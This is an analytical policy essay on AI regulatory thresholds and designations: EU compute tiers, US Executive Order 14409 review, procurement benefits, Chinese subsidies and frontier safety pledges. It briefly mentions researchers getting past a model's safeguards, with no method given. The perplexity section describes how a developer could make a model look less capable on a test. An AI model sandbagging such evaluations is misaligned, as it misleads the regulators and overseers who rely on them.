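A developer also has to know which operations count toward a threshold. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to include all compute that adds to a model's capabilities. This covers later fine-tuning and the generation of private training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model used to teach a smaller one (distillation).

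The exclusion for parent models gives developers a lawful way to stay in the lower tier. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^25 operations on a parent model that it never sells. It spends another 1 × 10^24 generating text with the parent and 6 × 10^24 training a small model on that text. Only the last two amounts count, so the small model's training compute is 7 × 10^24 operations. This looks like the avoision that Yew and colleagues describe, but developers also distil models because small ones are cheaper to run. The Commission could still designate the small model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities.

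Providers near the threshold also have some discretion in estimating compute. They may use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A provider could therefore report a model with a true compute between 7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 as above or below the threshold without exceeding the margin. A provider that chose its estimate to get a particular tier would not be using its best judgement, but an authority would struggle to prove this. The Commission does expect providers to document their assumptions.

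### What each threshold triggers

The EU uses a threshold of 10^23 operations as a sign that a model generating language, images or video is general-purpose, and a higher threshold of 10^25 for the upper tier. California and New York set theirs at 10^26. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, leaves the threshold to a government decree, which uses 10^26 together with other criteria.

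| Law | Threshold (operations) | Revenue test | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | More than $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | More than $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents |
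| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 | None for these duties | Assess and reduce risks over the system's life, prepare for safety incidents |

Because of the American revenue test, a start-up with $50 million in revenue that trains a model above 10^26 operations has a "frontier model" under Californian law but escapes the heavier duties. In the payoff model, it gets whatever the label is worth at little added compliance cost. However, at the prices in the Mistral estimate, 10^26 operations would cost nearly 180 million euros. Only a start-up with wealthy investors could afford that, and it would presumably want the model more than the label.

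### Ways into and out of the EU's upper tier

A provider may have to notify the Commission before it has trained the model, because developers reserve computing power in advance and can usually tell whether a run will cross the threshold. The notification must give the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how the provider estimated it.

At present, a provider triggers a notification only by crossing 10^25 operations or by making a large enough change to a model already in the upper tier. A provider cannot enter the tier just by announcing that its model is dangerous. To get the label for a smaller model, it would have to inflate its compute figure, persuade the Commission to designate the model, or do more training.

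A developer already close to the threshold can afford the extra training needed to cross it. At the Mistral prices, going from 9 × 10^24 to 10^25 operations would cost about 1.8 million euros. The developer would then belong in the upper tier, so crossing the threshold would be strategic classification without over-classification. But a provider can already volunteer for that tier's commitments under the code of practice, so the developer would gain only the official label from the extra spending.

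Entering the tier by modifying someone else's model is harder. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that a company that modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure and the original model is in the upper tier, the threshold is a third of 10^25.

Few modifications come close to using a third of the original model's compute. Nvidia's fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1-70B used about 10^20 operations, roughly one part in 80,000 of the original's compute. AI Singapore trained the same model on another 200 billion tokens, using about 1% of the original compute. Llama 3.1-70B is not an upper-tier model, but these proportions suggest how far ordinary modifications fall short. A company would need about 1.3 × 10^25 operations to enter the tier by modifying Llama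 3.1-405B, more than it would need to train a new model past the threshold.

A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can also get out of the higher tier by showing that the model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider and advises it to submit benchmark results, or forecasts if the model is unfinished, along with details such as the model's size and training data. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. It won't accept the argument that safeguards have made a powerful model safe, because it treats safeguards as part of the provider's duties in the tier.

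The duties still apply while the provider argues its case, and end only when it learns that the Commission has agreed. The Commission can reverse its decision if the facts change or the provider misled it.

The rebuttal could eventually show whether any provider values the label. "Most advanced" is a moving standard, and the best models of late 2026 are far ahead of those that first crossed 10^25 operations in 2023. A provider that trains a modest model with 1.1 × 10^25 operations today probably has a good case for leaving the tier. If it stays anyway, it may value the label, find the duties light, or want to avoid a dispute with the Commission. An outsider could narrow down the reasons by checking whether the provider mentions its status to customers.

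### Looking for bunching

Bunching analysis is the standard way to find out whether a threshold changes behaviour. An economist counts the cases in narrow bands on both sides of the threshold, fits a smooth curve to the bands further away, and uses it to predict the number of cases near the threshold. If developers were avoiding the EU's upper tier, there would be more models just below 10^25 operations than the curve predicts, and fewer just above. If they were seeking it, the surplus would be just above.

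The most recent public count, by the research group Epoch AI, includes 33 models at or above 10^25 operations as of mid-2025 and another 22 that are probably below but might not be. It leaves out models that are clearly below 10^25, so it can't show a surplus of them. *Compute-intensive models* is slightly older but covers models on both sides of 10^25, and its figures largely match Epoch AI's.

In that table, 15 models have estimated compute between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25. Four of them reuse another model's training, which leaves 11 separate training runs. Eight models are between 10^25 and 2 × 10^25, and another ten are between 2 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25.

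The 11 to 8 split near the line is what we would expect if nobody cared about the threshold. If each of the 19 models were equally likely to be on either side, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 65% of the time. A fitted curve would probably predict a few more models below the line than above it, since smaller models tend to be more common. At least 15 of the 19 would have to be on the same side for chance to be an unlikely explanation, so several developers could have adjusted their training runs without a noticeable effect on the split.

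Errors in the estimates further weaken the test. When developers don't publish enough details, Epoch AI infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute and found that its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. All 19 models are within a factor of 2.2 of the threshold, so an error of that size could put any of them on the wrong side.

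Estimates from published details are better, but they can also differ. For Llama 3.1-70B, the formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 and the hardware method gives almost exactly 10^25, so the table uses a figure in between. The American start-up Inflection AI said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4. That would be about 8.4 × 10^24, but Epoch AI lists the model at 10^25 because it assumes Inflection used at least as much as for its previous model. If a developer had deliberately stopped just short of the threshold, an estimate like this could hide it.

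The biggest problem is that every model in the table came out before the EU's duties for these models began in August 2025. The Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, and models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Some developers may have planned ahead, since legislators agreed on the threshold in late 2023. But the table is mainly useful as a baseline for later models.

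Even with more data, bunching in Epoch AI's estimates could reveal only real changes in training. If a provider used 1.2 × 10^25 operations but told the Commission it used 9 × 10^24, an independent estimate would still place the model above the threshold. To detect such misreporting, the Commission would have to compare independent estimates with the providers' own records.

The American and South Korean threshold may be easier to study in a few years if more models exceed it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2027 projection ranged from 10 to 80, depending on investment and other trends. In the mid-2025 count, only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above that level, and the estimate for Opus 4 was speculative.

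### What developers disclose and dispute

With so few models to count, the behaviour of individual developers may tell us more. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets. There seems to be no public record so far of which providers have notified the Commission. A complete list would identify the developers in the tier, but not those that had successfully argued that their models don't belong in it.

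Most leading developers don't publish their compute figures. Epoch AI rates its estimates as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models above the EU threshold, and none of the nine comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *Compute-intensive models* gives a 90% confidence interval of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4, so outsiders can't be sure that even this model crossed the threshold. But this secrecy is poor evidence that developers are avoiding the threshold, because a provider above it has to give the Commission its figure regardless of what it publishes, and has good commercial reasons to hide the figure from competitors.

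Other developers advertise their scale. In November 2023 Inflection AI announced that it had trained Inflection-2 with about 10^25 operations and called it "the best model in the world for its compute class". A few weeks later, EU negotiators chose the same number as their threshold. xAI said publicly that it had trained Grok-3 with around 15 times the compute of Grok-2. These companies evidently thought that large training runs impressed customers or investors, but they didn't need a legal tier to advertise their compute.

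Some developers resist parts of the regime without disputing their tier. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, as PPC Land reported when the Commission published its guidelines in July 2025. Refusing the code doesn't take a model out of the upper tier, and it may bring more requests for information, because the provider has to demonstrate compliance another way. Meta had also published a compute figure of 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1-405B, nearly four times the threshold, which it probably would not have done if it wanted to pass as a lower-tier provider.

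The clearest sign of developers' preferences is how much they have scaled up. GPT-4 used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations in 2023, and Grok-3 used about 4.6 × 10^26 less than two years later. The threshold evidently did not deter xAI. The duties may cost little compared with what a much larger model can earn, so a company can dislike the tier and still cross the threshold. The developers most likely to respond to the threshold are those for whom a slightly smaller model would work just as well, and they get the least public attention.

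### Compute as a stand-in for danger

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and training methods let smaller models outperform larger ones, and a developer can improve a model's answers by using more compute when it runs, which a training-compute threshold does not count. Yew and colleagues cite earlier work that calls the EU's threshold a proxy that companies can game.

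The 2025 table lists DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest reasoning models when it came out in January 2025, at an estimated 5.2 × 10^24 operations, about half of the EU threshold. Aramco's model, which the company trained partly on 90 years of its own history, is above the threshold. Few people would consider R1 the less risky of the two, even though it used less compute.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended a more limited use of compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They proposed using it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and then using tests of those models to determine what their developers have to do. Compute suits the first step because a developer can estimate it easily and before training, when nobody can yet test the model.

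The EU's system is fairly close to what Heim and Koessler recommend. The European Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy", providers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a capable model that used less compute. The main difference is that the full duties apply at once, before anyone has examined the model more closely.

Hooker's criticism is strongest where compute alone decides the tier, and it applies to errors in both directions. As methods improve, a larger number of dangerous models will fall below 10^25 operations, and as computing gets cheaper, a larger number of ordinary models will exceed it. The Commission can raise the threshold to exclude ordinary models, but it would then have to rely more on designation to catch capable models trained with less compute.

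### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that the industry agree on limits to AI development and use perplexity, a measure of the model itself, as the shared metric (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

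Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. This is about the same uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better predictor has a lower perplexity. Two models' perplexities are comparable only if the models predict the same text, and a fair comparison also has to account for differences in how they divide it into tokens.

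Perplexity is attractive because it would reflect better training methods, which a compute threshold misses. If a developer found a way to get the same predictions from half the training compute, its model's perplexity would stay the same.

But perplexity would not capture some kinds of progress. Developers also improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at writing software, for example, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer close to a perplexity limit could therefore keep making its model more capable with little change in its measured perplexity.

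Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would be tempted to make their models look less capable, since a lower perplexity brings more restrictions. A developer could do this crudely by making the model's predictions less confident during the test. If a low perplexity instead brought prestige or contracts, a developer could train its model on the test passages to make the model look more capable than it is. Testers could make that harder by using unpublished text. They would have more trouble with a model that gained its most dangerous skills through reinforcement learning, even if no one had manipulated its perplexity score.

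## What contracts, subsidies and access come with a government designation?

Government contracts, subsidies and offers of early access go mostly to AI companies that have capable models or have completed a required procedure. Governments rarely reward a company for being risky, so overstating risk can help a company only where the benefit depends on risk or where officials can't tell risk from capability.

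Danger and capability are harder to separate in AI than in hospital equipment. A hospital may pay more for a scanner with sharper images and refuse to buy one that hasn't passed a safety inspection, but it won't pay extra for a higher risk of injuring patients. An AI model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair them or help a criminal break in, so a government may want to buy the model for the same skill that makes it want to restrict who else can use it.

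### What Executive Order 14409 offers

The NSA's director uses the classified hacking test to decide which models belong to the American tier of covered frontier models. Under the order published in the Federal Register, the director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The developer of a qualifying model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

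The public may have to wait longer than 30 days, because the period ends when the partners get the model and the order sets no date for a general release.

| Section of the order | Possible effect on the developer | Does it depend on designation? |
|---|---|---|
| 2(c)(iii) | CISA makes it easier for public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure to get its model, "where appropriate" | Yes |
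| 2(e) | It may get a grant for AI that finds software flaws, if existing programmes have money | No |
| 3(b)(ii) | It delays release by up to 30 days while the government examines the model | Yes |
| 3(b)(iii) | It has a say in who gets the model early, but no longer the only say | Yes |

A say in choosing early customers is a doubtful benefit. Developers used to choose these customers themselves, so sharing the choice with officials is a loss unless they bring in customers the developer could not have reached alone. Officials might do so under section 2(c)(iii), which names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users. The order does not specify who would pay for their access.

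The order created no new fund for grants. It only gave the White House budget office 30 days to find out whether any existing grant programme had money for AI that detects vulnerabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the whole order relies on money Congress had already approved. A start-up whose narrow bug-finding tool falls far below the NSA's threshold could apply for a grant on the same terms as the largest developer.

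The biggest potential customers are the national security agencies. A separate memorandum, which President Trump signed three days later, directs them to make "the most advanced frontier models" broadly available to their staff. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that it also directs them to form deeper partnerships with AI companies. The memorandum calls for government help with securing data centres and advanced AI, which the Congressional Research Service thinks could include joint testing and technical support. The Service's summary describes access in terms of how advanced a model is and doesn't mention the NSA's designation, so an agency could presumably buy an excellent model for analysing documents even if it was poor at hacking.

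None of these benefits is guaranteed. The order states that it creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce in court, so a designated developer could not sue an agency that ignored its model.

The drawbacks are more definite. A developer that takes part may face probing questions about its model's architecture, training data and safety tests, according to the Congressional Research Service. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that giving the government access to a model before release puts trade secrets at risk, and that developers may not know in advance whether their model meets the threshold. A developer that disagrees with the NSA's decision has few grounds to contest it, because the record is classified and the order defines no standard. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, concludes that developers have limited ability to challenge a designation.

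Delay could cost a developer even more than losing trade secrets. Suppose it expects a new model to bring in $3 million a day for 150 days, until rivals catch up. A review that takes 30 days off this period would cost it $90 million, a fifth of the total. The loss is smaller if rivals' models go through the same review, and it may be close to zero if the developer would have spent those 30 days on its own safety tests anyway.

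### How officials have controlled access

Officials were restricting powerful models before they had finished designing the process. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber-defenders. Three days later the government put export controls on both. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to keep foreign nationals from using the models but couldn't check anyone's nationality in real time, so it cut off all its users.

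The government imposed the controls after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic tested several less capable models and found that they could identify the same flaws, but it still trained a new filter to block the technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after almost three weeks offline.

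The Commerce Department imposed these controls under its export powers, not under Executive Order 14409. The order rules out mandatory licensing of AI models only under its own section on frontier models, so other departments kept whatever powers they already had. A developer that avoids designation can therefore still face restrictions.

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

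OpenAI rated Sol's risk lower under its own framework, reporting that the model had not reached "Critical", the framework's highest level for hacking ability, because in tests on Firefox and Chrome it found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. According to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, the company sent officials the names of proposed customers and the officials gave feedback. OpenAI agreed to this as a short-term step but did not want it to become the "long-term default".

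By mid-July the government seemed to have taken more control over the choice of partners. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak gave selected organisations early access for cyber-defence. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the partner lists for both now needed government approval. Quartz (2026), also relying on CNBC, reported that under a new programme named Gold Eagle, a central government body would decide which partners could use new models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. If the sources are right, the "joint" choice of partners in the order is now closer to the companies suggesting partners and the government deciding.

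Officials finished the framework by the order's deadline at the start of August but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that outsiders didn't know, among other things, which models it covers. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that this secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules.

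Outsiders know about the framework mostly through people whom officials briefed at the White House on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model must be closed-source (with private weights), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two criteria. During the 30 days, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Officials also asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which makes it harder to complete the review before training ends.

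The limit on employee use could be expensive. Developers use their own unreleased models for programming and research, so a company could lose a month's use of its best model as well as a month of sales.

GPT-6 Astra went through the government's review before OpenAI released it in September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a "productive process" and, in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), stressed that it was voluntary: "But we of course did it." Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its own Critical level. Fortune (2026) reported that the release was a few weeks late and that the first testers with full access to the model's hacking abilities included the US government. But OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety tests, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), so it is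 unclear how much of the delay, if any, the government caused.

Altman's "of course" suggests that refusing was not a serious option. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thinks companies cannot refuse once the White House sees a national security risk in a model, according to 高's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Anthropic had by then promised much more than the order asks for, including staff to work alongside government testers and computing power for government research. Companies may do these things because they believe in them, because they want good relations with an important customer, or because they have seen the effects of export controls.

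### Could a developer exaggerate its way in?

Because the NSA tests the model itself, a developer that overstates its model's risk gains nothing unless the model passes. The payoff model must therefore multiply the benefit by the chance of passing. If designation were worth a net $20 million and a weak model had a 1% chance of passing by accident, asking for a decision would be worth at most $200,000. The order sets no penalty for an unsuccessful request, but the developer would have to reveal information about its model and would learn nothing it could advertise.

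The framework's undefined terms leave more room for persuasion than a benchmark threshold does. Officials who have to decide whether a model is "state-of-the-art" may listen to its developer. They also need to know which models to look at, and a dramatic briefing could get their attention. This gives developers an incentive to overstate risk, but there seems to be no evidence that any developer has gotten a model into the tier this way. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for basing such decisions on verifiable evidence instead of trust in institutions.

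When the government restricted their models, developers argued that the risk was limited, which is the opposite of overstating it. Anthropic argued that the technique reported in Fable 5's case exposed no special hacking ability, and OpenAI pointed out that Sol was below its Critical level. Both statements may well be true, and the payoff model predicts both from a company that loses more from the restrictions than it gains. Neither company denied that its model was capable. In June, Anthropic had announced that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world.

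The framework covers only closed-source models, so a developer could avoid the tier's review and 30-day delay by publishing its model's weights. Few leading developers would give away their best model for that reason, but a company that already planned to publish its weights would be exempt without changing its plans.

Some of those companies would apparently prefer to have their models covered. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports a worry that customers will switch from open models to closed ones that look "government-approved". This is the best sign so far that the label itself could be valuable, but it is only a worry, and no sales figures support it. The government publishes no list of covered models, so customers can learn of a review only from the developer or the press. Buyers would be treating the label as a sign of quality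 or official trust, even though the test measures how well a model can hack.

Demand for early access is easier to see. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a place among the trusted partners as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". A partner gets to use a powerful model before its competitors and bears none of the developer's costs. If anyone has a motive to exaggerate, it is probably the companies seeking a place. For example, a company that sells billing software to two utilities could describe itself as essential to the power grid. Officials would have to judge the claim without published criteria, and outsiders could not check their decision. The company would be overstating how much damage an attack on it could do, which is a claim about risk, but not about the risk of an AI model.

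### Defence and civilian contracts

The largest known awards to developers as a group came in July 2025, almost a year before the order, when the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The department called the four "frontier AI companies", so the contracts could easily be read as payment for belonging to a tier.

No American regulatory tier for frontier AI existed when the Defense Department awarded the companies their contracts. In January 2025, President Trump had rescinded the previous administration's AI order, which required developers to report very large training runs, and California did not enact its frontier law until that September. The department used the word "frontier" to describe the companies' technology, and a company could not have won a contract by exceeding a threshold or filing a form.

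Capability is therefore a better explanation than legal status, but it is hard to separate from reputation. A buyer who can't easily compare models may rely on which companies are widely called frontier developers. A company with a strong reputation and a weak model, or the reverse, would best distinguish the two explanations, but the four companies chosen had both strong reputations and strong models. Four awards are also too few for any statistical method to separate the two much better.

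The $200 million was also the most the department could spend. It committed only about $2 million when it signed its agreement with OpenAI in June 2025. A company that exaggerated its abilities to get such a contract would still have had to deliver working prototypes to earn most of the money. Medicare, by contrast, pays an insurer for a recorded diagnosis even if no treatment follows.

Civilian agencies have offered developers even less money directly. TechRadar's *Google has an all-new Gemini AI service* reports that Google agreed to supply its Gemini for Government package for $0.47 in a deal with the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies. The price was to last only until 2026. Google presumably wanted agencies to get used to its software and pay more later. It gained access to a large customer through its low price, and the risk level of its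 models played no visible part.

Future government contracts may depend more on safety testing. In May 2026 the White House's cyber office was drafting a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test AI models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI at about the same time. If governments bought only models that had passed such tests, a developer would have to comply to win a contract and would want to present its model as safe.

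The Defense Department designated Anthropic itself a supply chain risk less than a year after awarding it one of the four contracts. Anthropic's models had not become less capable in the meantime. MLex's *US says model opacity, trust breakdown behind Anthropic risk designation* reports that the government defended the decision by citing the opacity of AI models and a breakdown of trust with the company. Such a designation discourages other buyers from using a supplier, so no company would exaggerate risk to get it.

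### South Korea's preference for assessed products

South Korea's AI Basic Act ties a public purchasing preference to its "high-impact" risk tier, which covers AI systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed areas such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. Article 35(1) asks companies that offer a high-impact product to try to assess beforehand how it could affect fundamental rights. Under Article 35(2), public bodies that want to use a high-impact product must give priority consideration to products that have had this assessment. Article 30 gives a similar preference to high-impact AI that an outside body has verified or certified.

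Under these articles, a supplier gets priority for having assessed its high-impact tool, not just for having a tool in that tier. Suppose a public agency is choosing between two high-impact tools that rank job applicants. If only one supplier has assessed its tool, the agency must consider that tool first. It can still buy the other, because the Act sets no quota or price advantage. If the agency wants a plain CV database, which is outside the tier, Article 35(2) doesn't apply and neither supplier has priority.

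A company near the boundary could conceivably call its product high-impact to gain priority. For example, the maker of the CV database, whose search function may or may not amount to selecting candidates, could assess its product and ask for priority over an unassessed ranking tool. It would then have to accept the duties in Article 34, which include a risk management plan, human oversight and records of its safety measures.

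The claim would also be fairly easy to check. Article 33 requires the company to review whether its product is high-impact and lets the company ask the science ministry for confirmation, so an agency that doubted the claim could ask to see the ministry's answer. In the payoff model, q would be higher than under the EU's rules, where no authority routinely looks for overstated risk.

The company could get much of the advantage honestly by voluntarily assessing its database and showing the agency the result. Public buyers tend to like documented products, even without a legal preference for them. There seems to be no documented case of a Korean supplier overstating its impact to win a public contract, though the Act has been in force only since January 2026.

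### Chinese payments for registration

Some Chinese local governments give companies cash for completing the registration of a generative AI model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Article 17 of China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI requires companies to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if their service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this means registering the model with the regulator, which examines, among other things, the training data and how the model answers sensitive questions. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed registration.

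Several cities and districts advertise one-off payments, which vary in amount, to local companies that complete registration. Local officials want AI companies to settle in their area, and registration is a simple way to identify those with a finished product.

Registration is a compliance status and does not rate a model's risk, so a registered poetry generator and a registered medical chatbot have the same status. A company that described its model as unusually dangerous would probably have a harder time registering it, and its city would not pay it a larger subsidy. The subsidy therefore gives most applicants a reason to make their models look safe.

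The exception is a company that didn't need to register because it uses generative AI only internally, which the interim measures do not cover. Suppose its district pays 500,000 yuan for a registration and preparing the application costs 300,000. The company could open its internal tool to the public, register it and keep the remaining 200,000. This would be a strategic choice of legal category without any false claim if the tool really became a public service, but the company would be overstating its reach to get the money if the public version existed only on paper.

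Chinese regulators judge a service's risk partly by its public reach, so this payment would come close to a cash reward for overstating risk. The local government could easily prevent that by waiting a year before paying and asking how many people had used the service.

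## Do developers gain by claiming frontier status or warning about their own models?

AI companies can make themselves look important without a government designation by signing a public pledge for frontier developers or announcing that one of their own models is dangerous. Signing a pledge has required so little that several companies without a leading model have done it. Warnings are harder to judge. When Anthropic warned about its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, much of what it said was true and its standing seems to have risen, but neither fact shows why it gave the warning.

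### Pledges for frontier developers

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks, to decide what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. The 16 were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. A few others joined later.

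The commitments defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Several signatories had no such model. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government-backed laboratory in Abu Dhabi, had trained its largest model, Falcon 180B, on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4, a model that was by then a year old. Inflection AI had come closer to the frontier, but two of its founders and most of its staff had left for Microsoft two months before the summit.

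These companies did not necessarily claim anything false, since a company can promise to handle a frontier model carefully before it has one. But a customer who saw Samsung and OpenAI on the same list could easily assume they built similar models.

An earlier White House pledge had an even more mixed membership. According to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), the companies that joined in September 2023 included Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, and Scale AI, which supplies training data. Their promises included testing products before release and protecting them against theft. Some promises applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company without such a model gave up very little by signing.

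Fewer companies joined the newest pledge, the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it calls for internal controls on models, outside evaluation and a board-level committee to review progress. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump published the text as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". That title flatters the signatories, although Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.

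Nvidia is the only one of the six that is mainly a chipmaker. It also trains models, and in June it released Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters but was not a leading model. The model scored 47.7 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 53.9 for Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter*. Nvidia had little need for the other signatories' prestige, since most leading developers already depend on its chips. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the earlier pledges, are not among the six, and it is unclear whether the White House asked them.

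In the payoff model, signing a pledge costs almost nothing for a company with no dangerous model to test, and nobody fines it for exaggerating its importance, so even a slight benefit would make signing worthwhile. Customers should learn little from a signature, because Spence's condition requires a signal to cost more for companies that lack the quality it is meant to show, and a pledge costs them less. No study seems to have measured whether signing brings in customers or investors.

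### Raising the safety level as a precaution

OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared automated misinformation, and released the full model that November after smaller versions had not caused that harm, according to Entrepreneur Loop's *Is Anthropic’s “Too Dangerous to Release” Claim Just Brilliant AI Safety Marketing*. By 2025 the leading developers had written rules for such decisions, and Anthropic and OpenAI moved models into a higher tier without being sure the models belonged there.

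Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 in May 2025. *Activating ASL-3 protections* says the company had not determined whether the model needed that level. Anthropic's policy requires stronger protection if a model reaches a capability threshold, or if the company can't yet show that the model is far enough below it. The threshold here concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it acted early because its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution, and because it wanted to practise using the protections before it needed them.

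The higher level placed burdens on Anthropic and its users. The company used more than 100 security controls to protect the model from theft, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. It also added filters that took extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust these measures if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

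OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks online, and again the next month for GPT-5. It treated both as High capability in biology and chemistry and also described this as a precaution, acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that they could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

These decisions fit the definition of precautionary classification, and Opus 4 was arguably in the correct tier, because Anthropic's rule counts unresolved doubt as a reason for the higher level. They would also have suited a company that wanted its model to look powerful. A company's response to reassuring later tests could help show which motive it had. A cautious company should be more willing to lower the level than one that values the label, although either might keep the protections because it had already paid for them.

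### The warning about Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said was too good at hacking for general release. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

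Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic planned to release models of this class more widely once it could block their most dangerous outputs.

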